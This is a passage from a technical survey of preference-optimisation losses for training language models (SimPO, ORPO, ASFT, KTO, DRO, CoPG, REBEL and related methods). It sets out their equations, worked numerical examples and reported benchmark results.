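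Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate less, to 16.8%. As γ increased, the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less probable. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *SimPER* that the best γ varied a good deal between models. Their alternative loss, which has neither β nor γ, is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities minus the same mean for the preferred answer. Because the loss uses these means and not their logarithms, the gradient from a rejected answer shrinks as that answer becomes improbable.

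### Averaging leads to a different optimum

The KL-regularised optimum reweights whole answers by their rewards, so the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards change by the same factor, whatever their lengths.

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, worked out what happens when the log-ratios in DPO or IPO are averages. The reward then corresponds to

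r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z′(x)

where Z′ is a new constant for each prompt, which cancels between two answers as before. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · ( r(x, y)/β − log Z′(x) ) )

The length now multiplies the reward inside the exponential. Suppose both answers in the table above have a value of r/β that exceeds log Z′ by 0.02. The 50-token answer becomes 2.7 times as probable and the 200-token answer 55 times. If r/β is instead 0.02 below log Z′, the factors are 0.37 and 0.018. Averaging gives both answers the same change per token, so the change in a whole answer's probability grows exponentially with its length. The resulting policy still solves a KL-regularised problem, but the KL divergence is between length-normalised versions of the policy and the reference model.

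SimPO is further from the original objective. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that it can be read as having a uniform reference policy. If a reference model chose every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, every answer would have an average log-probability of −log V, which cancels in the difference between the two answers' scores. SimPO with γ = 0 is therefore averaged DPO with this reference model.

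The case for averaging is practical. Supervised fine-tuning already averages its loss over tokens, and averaging also helped when Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and averaged versions of both. During the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions gave more reward at a given length. Averaging raised the best β thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. That factor is close to the length of a typical summary in the dataset, as one would expect if averaging mostly rescales the margin.

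By the end of the second epoch, however, the averaged versions wrote longer summaries than the originals. All four methods produced some summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation, and averaging made this worse. The result supports averaging combined with early stopping, but it comes from one task, and the judge was a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

### ORPO

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers in the Helpful and Harmless data. The log-probability of the rejected answers also rose, because both kinds of answer share a domain and a style and the supervised loss has no term that lowers the probability of rejected answers. ORPO adds such a term, and so trains a pretrained model in a single stage.

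Let P be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, P(y|x) = exp( log π(y|x) / |y| ), and let its odds be P/(1 − P). Writing P_w and P_l for the two answers, the loss is

L_ORPO = −log P_w − λ log σ( log[P_w/(1 − P_w)] − log[P_l/(1 − P_l)] )

The first term is the supervised loss, and λ sets the weight of the second. Hong and colleagues used λ values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

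Odds differ noticeably from probabilities only when P is fairly large. Raising P from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the log-odds by 0.41 and the log-probability by 0.18, whereas raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 increases them by 0.19 and 0.18. For whole-sequence probabilities as small as exp(−25), the distinction would vanish, so the odds ratio has an effect only because ORPO averages over tokens. *RainbowPO* (2024) accordingly describes ORPO as a relative of CPO, which also adds a supervised term, and ORPO differs in using length normalisation and odds.

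The gradient contains a factor of 1/(1 − P) for each answer. Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when P is low, but it is 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient more for answers to which the model already assigns a high probability.

### From ORPO to ASFT

Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses the same odds without comparing the two answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, argue that losses built on the Bradley–Terry model lower the rejected answer faster than they raise the preferred one, and they give each answer its own term:

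−log σ( log[P_w/(1 − P_w)] ) − log σ( −log[P_l/(1 − P_l)] )

The logistic function undoes the log-odds, since σ(log[P/(1 − P)]) = P. The expression therefore reduces to

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l)

which is the ordinary loss for a classifier that should label the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0. The full ASFT loss multiplies this by a weight and adds −log P_w again as a supervised term.

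The same step simplifies ORPO. Its logistic term equals P_w(1 − P_l) divided by P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w), and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log[ P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) ]

The first two terms make up the ASFT loss. The bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities P_w and P_l happens. It is therefore at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. With P_w = 0.6 and P_l = 0.5, the ASFT loss is 1.20 and the ORPO loss is 0.51. With P_w = 0.5 and P_l = 0.001, the ORPO loss is almost zero because P_w is already far above P_l, while the ASFT loss is still 0.69 and training continues to raise the probability of the preferred answer.

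Both expressions already contain −log P_w, the quantity that the separate supervised term adds. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra term was redundant and tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. One-stage ORPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.8%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on the preference term alone reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage lowered this to 13.4%, so the better starting point alone does not explain the gain. ASFT improved less, from 14.5% to 16.4%.

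One possible reason is the learning rate. The best rate for one-stage ORPO was 20 times the best rate for applying its preference term after fine-tuning. A single stage has to use the same rate for learning to answer and for the finer task of learning to prefer one answer over another.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log-odds by a new coefficient β, which the original losses implicitly fix at 1. Without the supervised term, λ only rescales the whole loss, which the Adam optimiser largely cancels, whereas β changes the loss's shape. At a log-odds gap of 3, the weight on an ORPO pair is 0.05 with β = 1 and 0.35 with β = 0.2, so with a smaller β the model keeps learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. On the Reddit summaries, tuning β raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. On general instructions with the 8B model, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points.

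### Less memory, no anchor

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a second copy to serve as the reference takes up 70–140 GB, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Removing it saves a smaller share of total memory than this might suggest, because training also stores gradients and optimiser states. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs, Meng and colleagues measured about 10% less peak memory per GPU for SimPO than for a standard DPO implementation, and about 20% less run time. They add that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if it runs the reference model separately from training. This takes only one pass over the dataset, because the reference model never changes. ORPO needs no reference model either, and in its original form it also skips the separate supervised stage, though the results above indicate that skipping it is not worthwhile.

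Without a reference model, neither loss penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Two policies that give the stored answers the same probabilities have the same loss, regardless of where each started. ORPO's supervised term keeps the probability of the preferred answers high, which ties the policy to the dataset rather than to the starting model. The learning rate and the number of training steps therefore have to limit the drift.

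Meng and colleagues found that SimPO can keep a fairly small KL divergence from the reference model even though its loss has no reference term. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they learned earlier. But they measured the divergence on preferred answers from a held-out set, and it could be larger on the policy's own answers. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, although they did not see this happen with proper tuning.

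When the loss has no reference model, raising β does not keep the policy close to its starting point. Under DPO, a very large β makes the gradient fade while the policy is still close to the reference model. A reference-free loss compares the answers' probabilities directly, so a large β gives a strong gradient on every pair that the starting model ranks wrongly, until the order reverses. Accordingly, in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence of ORPO and ASFT did not begin near zero even at high β.

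## Training on single rated answers: KTO and DRO

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply, the log gains one prompt, one answer and one rating. With no second answer to the same prompt, the normalising constant no longer cancels. At the optimum, the rating satisfies

r(x, y) = V(x) + β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where V(x) = β log Z(x) is the value of the prompt. This is one equation with two unknowns, the value and the log-ratio.

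The missing value matters because the same rating can imply very different changes to an answer's probability. In this example, a thumbs-up is a reward of 1, a thumbs-down is 0, and β = 1. The reference model would get a thumbs-up for 95% of its answers to an easy prompt and 5% of its answers to a hard one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the following factors.

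| Prompt | Value | Answer with a thumbs-up | Answer with a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Hard | 0.08 | 2.50 | 0.92 |

A thumbs-up on an easy prompt gives almost no information about the answer's quality, since nearly every answer to that prompt gets one. Interpreting a single rating therefore requires a baseline for how highly answers to the same prompt tend to be rated. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and direct reward optimisation (DRO) handle this missing baseline differently.

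### KTO's loss

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each additional dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains. In experiments with money, the median person valued a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and felt a loss of the same size 2.25 times as strongly. On this scale, winning $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 about −129.

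KTO applies the idea to log-ratios instead of dollars. The exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function σ, which also flattens out away from the reference point. Write ρ for the answer's log-ratio and z₀ for the reference point. The loss is

λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(ρ − z₀) ) ] for a desirable answer

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ρ) ) ] for an undesirable one

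The weights λ_D and λ_U both default to 1, but unequal weights can compensate for an imbalance between good and bad ratings. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it directly would require sampling answers from the policy during training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses this estimate for every example in the batch, though Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

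Their intuition is that a policy which raises the probability of a good answer bluntly, along with much else, also raises z₀ and so gains nothing. But the gradient does not pass through z₀, so the reference point changes only the size of an update. For u = β(ρ − z₀), that size is proportional to

σ(u) · σ(−u)

which peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and fades in both directions. At u = −5, where the policy has made a supposedly good answer much less likely, it is 0.007. DPO gives a weight of 0.99 to a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by the same amount. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because such an example may be mislabelled. They also concede that KTO can underfit by ignoring examples that are hard but correct, and they suggest a lower β and more epochs as a remedy.

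### One reference point for every prompt

Richemond and colleagues object that a shared reference point amounts to one normalising constant for the whole batch. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) instead describes KTO as dropping the constant and maximising a model of human utility, for which the constant is irrelevant. On either account, KTO treats the easy and hard prompts above the same way. At the start of training, every log-ratio and z₀ are zero, so both thumbs-ups have the same weight. z₀ also cannot reverse an update, so a thumbs-up always pushes an answer's probability up, even where the optimal policy would lower it.

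KTO can still produce good models. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has several answers scored by a language model. They split preference pairs into separate desirable and undesirable answers and trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B for one epoch. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KTO reached 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the starting model. With only one of the two answers to each prompt, and so half the data, KTO reached 50.0%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, KTO and DPO scored nearly the same, at 58.6% and 58.2%.

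In another test, with Llama 7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after losing 90% of the desirable answers from its training data. This supports the claim that KTO does not depend on hidden pairs, because most of the undesirable answers no longer had a desirable counterpart.

Removing the shared reference point z₀ lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but KTO still beat DPO on both. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* cites other benchmarks on which KTO did worse than DPO and SimPO.

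Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for KTO when labellers disagree. If 60% prefer answer a and 40% prefer b, DPO's optimal policy can still produce b more often when b is sufficiently more likely under the reference model, whereas a KTO update with equal weights moves probability towards a. The comparison is uneven because it compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update, and DPO's first update also moves probability towards a. At β = 0.1, b would remain ahead only if the reference model made it more than 58 times as likely as a, and the KL penalty is meant to preserve a preference that strong.

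KTO has its own difficulty with disagreement. If a share p of raters like an answer and both weights are 1, the average loss is

p − (2p − 1) · σ( β(ρ − z₀) )

For a fixed z₀, KTO's expected loss keeps falling as ρ rises whenever p, the share of people who like the answer, exceeds one half. KTO therefore pushes ρ up without limit both for an answer that 51% of people like and for one that 99% like, although the gradient is weaker for the first.

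A logarithm changes this. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses −log σ(βρ − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − βρ) for a thumbs-down, where δ is a shift common to the whole dataset. The loss for one answer is now lowest when βρ − δ equals the log-odds of p, which is 0.04 for 51% approval and 4.6 for 99%. The loss also has a link to DPO. Write s_w and s_l for the implicit rewards of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Their two terms add up to

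log( 1 + exp(δ − s_w) + exp(s_l − δ) + exp(s_l − s_w) )

DPO's loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(s_l − s_w)), which lacks the two middle terms and is therefore always smaller. Reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and this bound is tightest when δ is midway between s_w and s_l. When the answers are not paired, the method sets δ midway between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers.

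*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) reports that this loss gives informative gradients across samples. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier tried the logarithmic form with KTO's own reference point and found that it performed worse, scoring 42.5% on GSM8K. Using a single δ for the whole dataset still does not answer the objection about easy and hard prompts.

### DRO's loss and its optimum

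DRO treats the value as a second thing to learn. Richemond and colleagues move every term of the optimality equation to one side and penalise the square of what remains:

L_DRO = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

The average is over the stored prompts and answers. The expression inside the square is the residual, and training adjusts both the policy π and the value function V to bring it closer to zero. Ratings can be any numbers, so a score of 9 out of 10 does not have to be converted to a thumbs-up.

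In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, suppose β = 1 and the value starts at 0.70, the average reward under the reference model. The policy equals the reference model, so all the log-ratios are zero.

| Answer | Reward | Residual at the start | Log-ratio at the optimum | Residual at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.7 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0 |

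At the optimum, the value is 1.03. Answer B shows why the value has to change during training. Its residual is positive at first, so the first update raises its probability. As the value rises past 1, the updates start to lower that probability, which ends slightly below where it began.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true value together always minimise the loss. They are the only minimum if the stored answers cover exactly the same set of answers as the reference model can produce. The proof is short. The loss is an average of squares, so it can be zero only if every residual is zero, and then

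π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β)

for every answer. The probabilities must sum to one, which forces exp(V(x)/β) to equal Z(x). Training can therefore adjust the policy and the value separately, without a constraint to tie them together, because only the correct combination reaches zero.

This argument depends on the coverage condition. If answer A is missing from the data, any V of 0.83 or more allows a policy with zero loss. With V = 2, for example, the policy gives B a probability of 0.11 and C 0.20, and the remaining 0.69 goes to A, the worst answer. Expected reward falls from 0.70 to 0.51, but the loss is still zero.

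No dataset covers every possible text, and a log with one answer per prompt falls far short. With such a log, a value network could memorise each rating, setting V(x) = r(x, y), and every residual would be zero even if the policy stayed equal to the reference model and learned nothing. DRO therefore relies on the value network generalising across similar prompts rather than fitting each rating exactly, which the theorem does not guarantee.

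### When the value is wrong

A second result in the paper bounds the damage from an inaccurate value. Fix some value function V and train only the policy until the loss is as low as it can go; call the result π_V. Let μ(y|x) be the distribution that produced the stored answers, and let W(x) be the value that would fit π_V best, which is the average of r − β log(π_V/π_ref) over answers from μ. Then for every answer

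| log( π_V(y|x) / π\*(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/β) · max | ( W(x) − V(x) ) · ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

where the maximum is over answers to the prompt. The first bracket is the error in the value, and the second measures how far the policy has moved from the data. If the policy still matches the data, a wrong value does no harm. Dividing by β makes a given error more costly when the KL penalty is weak.

The three answers illustrate the bound. If the reference model generates the data, β = 1 and V is fixed at zero, which is equivalent to omitting the value, the policy settles at probabilities of 0.307, 0.336 and 0.357 for A, B and C. The optimum is 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The policy has changed much less than it should, and B's probability has risen when it should have fallen. The largest error in log-probability is 0.54, for answer A, and the bound is 1.25.

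The guarantee is much weaker for long texts. If an answer's log-probability is 10 nats higher under the policy than under μ, the second bracket is about 22,000, so even a tiny error in the value makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Richemond and colleagues note that using a single value for all prompts recovers the optimal policy if the true value is the same for every prompt. A dataset that mixes trivial requests with hard ones is unlikely to meet that condition.

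### The two gradients of DRO-V

The version of DRO with a value network is called DRO-V. For each stored answer, a gradient step moves the value in proportion to

( r − V − βρ ) · ∇V

so a positive residual raises the predicted value. The policy's step, after Richemond and colleagues divide it by β, is

( r − V ) · ∇ log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇(ρ²)

The first part of the policy's update makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the prompt's value, and the second pulls the log-ratio back towards zero. Since ∇(ρ²) equals 2ρ ∇ log π, the two parts combine into the same residual multiplied by ∇ log π. The paper's pseudocode has ½ where the derivation gives β/2. The two agree at the default β = 1, but at any other setting the pseudocode's version would remove β from the update.

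Dividing by β was a practical choice that worked better in experiments. Richemond and colleagues suspect this is because the original loss is far more sensitive to one network's weights than to the other's.

The first part looks like an ordinary policy gradient from reinforcement learning, in which V would be a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make the updates less noisy. A baseline does not change the average update when the answers come from the current policy, because

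E[ V(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) ] = V(x) · ∇ Σ π(y|x) = V(x) · ∇1 = 0

With stored answers, the average is over μ, so the sum no longer reduces to a constant. Changing V then changes the average update and therefore the policy that training reaches, as the example with V fixed at zero shows. As in the pairwise losses, the squared penalty acts like a KL penalty only when the answers are sampled from the current policy.

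### DRO-V against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared KTO and DRO on UltraFeedback, with the scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, starting from instruction-tuned versions. T5 is an older design in which one half of the network processes the prompt and the other half generates the answer. They used Google's PaLM 2 to compare the models' answers side by side on five sets of 1,000 test prompts. For each method, they saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and used the one that did best against the supervised model.

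| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| DRO-V beats the supervised model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats the supervised model | 67.5% | 78.2% |

DRO-V won at both model sizes, with standard deviations of about one point on the head-to-head figures. In comparisons with the supervised model, however, its lead shrank from 11 points at the smaller size to 3 at the larger.

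The choice of β had a large effect on both methods. These are the 770-million-parameter models' win rates against the supervised model:

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

KTO did best at the highest β tested, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap. Richemond and colleagues describe no search over KTO's learning rate, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's performance was most sensitive to that setting. DRO-V's win rate varied only between 76.8% and 79.1% when its value network's learning rate was changed from 1e-5 to 5e-4.

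The training data also differed. DRO-V used the full scores, but KTO needs binary labels, so the team labelled an answer desirable if its score was above the batch average. These labels discard how good each answer is. They can also mark the best available answer to a hard prompt as undesirable and the worst answer to an easy prompt as desirable. Some of DRO-V's advantage may therefore come from richer ratings rather than from how it treats the normalising constant.

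Another experiment tested the value network's design, in shorter runs of 10,000 steps.

| Design | Wins over the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Separate networks, values vary within the batch | 76.6% |
| Separate networks, one value per batch | 72.1% |
| Shared network, one value per batch | 57.6% |
| Shared network, values vary within the batch | 55.5% |

Sharing one network between policy and value lowered DRO-V's score far more than using a single value for the whole batch. The single value lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is direct evidence that the constant should vary, but the effect is modest. Even with one value per batch, DRO-V scored above KTO's best result of 67.5%, which suggests that the constant doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

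Separate policy and value networks require more memory and computation. Richemond and colleagues also tried DRO-P, a policy-only variant that replaces the learned value with the best value for the current policy. The loss then becomes half the variance of r − βρ across answers to the same prompt. This variance can't be estimated from one answer per prompt, so DRO-P measures the variance across a batch of different prompts, which again assumes that they all have the same value. DRO-P improved on the supervised model but did less well than DRO-V.

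The paper tests DRO-V on one dataset, UltraFeedback, with one automated judge and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and it describes the study as limited in both tasks and scale. UltraFeedback has several answers per prompt, which can appear in the training data as separate records. These repeated prompts make the value easier to estimate, so the experiment did not test the case that motivates the method, a user log with one answer to each prompt.

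Later critics focus on the value network. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* argues that learning a policy and a value together gives up the simplicity and stability of fitting a policy alone. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, replace the network with an estimate from the stored answers to each prompt:

V(x) ≈ β log Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

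On a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, GPT-4o preferred answers from Faye and colleagues' method to DRO's 85% of the time and to the supervised model's 86% of the time. By that measure, DRO hardly improved on the supervised model, whereas it had won 81.5% of comparisons with the supervised model in the original experiment. However, Faye and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every method. They also report that DRO's KL divergence grew strongly on some models of 7–8 billion parameters.

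Their formula sums only over stored answers, so the target probabilities of those few answers add up to one. The loss therefore reaches zero only if the policy gives every other answer zero probability. If the reference model had produced the stored answers, a plain average of exp(r/β) over them would estimate Z without this side effect.

### Scoring each answer of a pair separately

A pointwise loss can also train on preference pairs by treating the preferred answer as good and the rejected one as bad. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than the choice of score. They group three such pointwise losses with ASFT. All three use log-ratios to a reference model, written here as ρ_w for the preferred answer and ρ_l for the rejected one.

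Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They imagine drawing an answer from either the optimal policy or the reference model and training a classifier to guess which. The classifier's correct output depends on Z, so they let the implicit reward absorb it. For a pair, the loss is

L_NCA = −log σ(βρ_w) − ½ log σ(−βρ_w) − ½ log σ(−βρ_l)

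The first two terms push the preferred answer's log-probability in opposite directions and balance when βρ_w = log 2, which gives ρ_w ≈ 6.9 nats at β = 0.1. The last term pushes the rejected answer's log-probability down without limit, though the push weakens as the log-probability falls.

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO), from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, adds two squared terms to a DPO loss without its β:

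L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + ( ρ_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( ρ_l + 1/(2β) )²

The squared terms are DRO's residuals with the value set to zero, the rewards set to ½ and −½, and each residual divided by β. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratios are +5 and −5, so each preferred answer should become about 148 times as likely as under the reference model. A policy cannot always meet this target for every good answer. If half of the reference model's answers are good, no policy can make all of them more than twice as likely.

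D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues proposed a third loss, APO-zero, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024):

L_APO-zero = −σ(βρ_w) + σ(βρ_l)

Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss summed over the two answers, with equal weights and z₀ fixed at zero.

At β = 0.1, the three losses each differ between log-ratios of +2 and −3 and log-ratios of −10 and −15, while the DPO loss is the same for both pairs.

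| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −10 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| NCA | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| Cal-DPO | 13.0 | 325.0 |
| APO-zero | −0.124 | −0.087 |

Raising the probability of the preferred answer is not always right, however. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a preference shows only that one answer is better than another, and the better one may still be worse than what the model would write itself. They estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers. For such data they propose APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more. The same reasoning applies to a thumbs-up. A stronger reference model gives a prompt a higher value, so training may need to lower the probability of an answer that it would have raised with a weaker reference model.

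They tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers to 32,000 prompts and scoring 18 checkpoints per run on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. When GPT-4 Turbo had revised the model's own answers to produce the preferred ones, APO-zero's best checkpoint gained 7.65 points and APO-down's lost 1.05. On the existing UltraFeedback answers, APO-down did better, gaining 2.70 points to APO-zero's 0.80. On a second version of the benchmark, the best checkpoints trained on the UltraFeedback answers had similar gains, of 4.80 and 4.65 points, but the average gain over all checkpoints was still higher for APO-down, at 3.52 points compared with 1.26 for APO-zero.

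## Training on several scored answers per prompt: CoPG, REBEL, QRPO and ShiQ

Suppose a language model gives three answers to a programming task: a program that passes every unit test, a program that passes 80% of them, and a reply with no code. Under the scoring rule in Cohere's *Command A* report (2025), these answers earn 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0. A preference dataset would record only that the first answer beats each of the other two, so DPO and IPO would apply the same loss to both pairs. At the KL-regularised optimum, however, the margin between two answers equals the difference in their rewards divided by β. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 nats between the first and second answers and 20 nats between the first and third.

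Numeric scores allow training towards these different margins. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) and REBEL fit the difference between two answers' scores. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) ranks each answer among the reference model's answers. ShiQ needs only one scored answer because it computes the prompt's value from the policy's outputs.

### CoPG's squared gap

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, wanted an offline objective for rewards of any kind, including unit tests and classifiers that check whether a summary follows from its source. Take two scored answers to the same prompt, y and y′, and write ρ and ρ′ for their log-ratios. The loss is

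L_CoPG = ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β(ρ − ρ′) )²

CoPG doesn't need labels for which answer is better. The paper presents the objective as each answer's log-likelihood, weighted by how far its reward exceeds the other's after subtracting part of the KL penalty from both. Expanding this shows that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the squared loss.

A gradient step changes the log-probability of y relative to y′ in proportion to the expression inside the brackets. In the running example, where answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the first update is twice as strong for C and A as for C and B. The updates stop when the margin reaches 2 for C and A and 1 for C and B. Training on two answers with equal scores also restrains the policy, because their target margin is zero. Preference datasets often leave out such ties.

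At the KL-regularised optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every answer, so the loss is zero for every pair. As with DRO, no other policy reaches zero if the data cover every answer that the reference model can produce. This holds regardless of who wrote the answers. A dataset with many more copies of A than of C changes which errors weigh most during training, but the same policy still reduces them all to zero. With only two stored answers per prompt, however, CoPG determines only the difference between their log-ratios.

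IPO is a special case of CoPG. Scoring the preferred answer ¼ and the rejected one −¼ turns CoPG's loss into IPO's, (½ − β · margin)². In general, CoPG replaces the constant ½ with the measured difference in score. Score differences add up in the same way as margins (the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus that between B and C), so CoPG's targets never conflict with one another, as IPO's can. Chen and colleagues similarly generalise DPO to scored answers with an objective called InfoNCA.

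A score, unlike a preference, has a scale. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 10, so a β tuned for one reward model may be far too high or too low for another.

### CoPG in small and large tests

Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tested the theory on a problem whose three possible answers have rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. They drew 10,000 pairs, taking one answer in each pair from a distribution that gave the worst answer a 70% probability and the other from a distribution that gave it 90%. CoPG still reached the optimal probabilities.

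IPO converged to a policy other than the optimum, even though the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. It optimises an answer's chance of beating an answer from the data, which for this dataset gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.22. An ordinary policy gradient on the stored answers did worse. Without a baseline, it ended up further from the optimum than the starting policy, and with the policy's average reward as the baseline, it converged to the wrong policy. CoPG's gradient has a similar form but uses the average penalised reward of the stored answers as its baseline.

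For a test on text, the team trained Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries for two epochs. They used a reward model as the true reward, both to score the summaries for CoPG and to choose the winners for DPO and IPO. Each method used its best β, which was 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. On 1,024 validation prompts, CoPG's reward rose fastest and reached the highest level, followed by IPO's and then DPO's. The comparison doesn't include KL divergence, so CoPG may have reached its higher reward by moving further from the reference model.

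DPO's last place is a little surprising, since in theory it recovers the reward when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Flet-Berliac and colleagues suggest that DPO would need several rankings of the same pair to learn the size of the reward gap. But if a reward model always ranks its higher-scoring summary first, the repeated rankings would all agree, and DPO has no finite solution in that case.

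### How Cohere used CoPG

Cohere applied CoPG to Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. For a prompt with k answers, the loss adds up the squared gaps over all pairs of answers and divides the sum by k − 1. The company trained separate expert models for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, then averaged their weights to make a single model.

The code expert used CoPG offline. Its reward was the share of unit tests passed, with at least four tests per program and −1 for a reply without code, and the training data also included preferences about style and documentation. Cohere took three measures to keep this stage stable:

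- It started from a merge of several models, which gave better results than starting from a single one.
- It mixed in steps of ordinary supervised training on high-quality code.
- It merged the trained model with the checkpoint from which training had started.

CoPG's proof guarantees the right optimum but does not show that a large network will reach it smoothly, and these precautions suggest that large networks often do not.

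Cohere also used the loss offline to teach the model to call tools, with preferences decided by a majority vote among at least three annotators. If each preference becomes a fixed pair of scores, the loss amounts to IPO.

In the final phase, CoPG ran online with two new answers per prompt. Its gradient is then the same as that of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online method that uses the other answers' rewards as the baseline for each answer. The same loss can therefore handle both stored and new answers. Cohere alternated these online steps with offline preference training until human ratings stopped improving, and found that this limited regressions and reduced exploitation of the reward model. Other stages used other losses, including IPO for the safety expert, so Command A's benchmark scores do not measure CoPG's contribution alone.

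### REBEL

*REBEL* uses the same squared loss but repeats the regression in rounds. In each round, the latest policy replaces the fixed reference model and normally generates new answers for the pairs. If training solved every round exactly, T rounds would multiply the starting model's probabilities by exp(T · r/β), up to normalisation. A single round with β divided by T has the same optimum, so extra rounds let the policy move further from the starting model. One round on stored answers is the same as CoPG.

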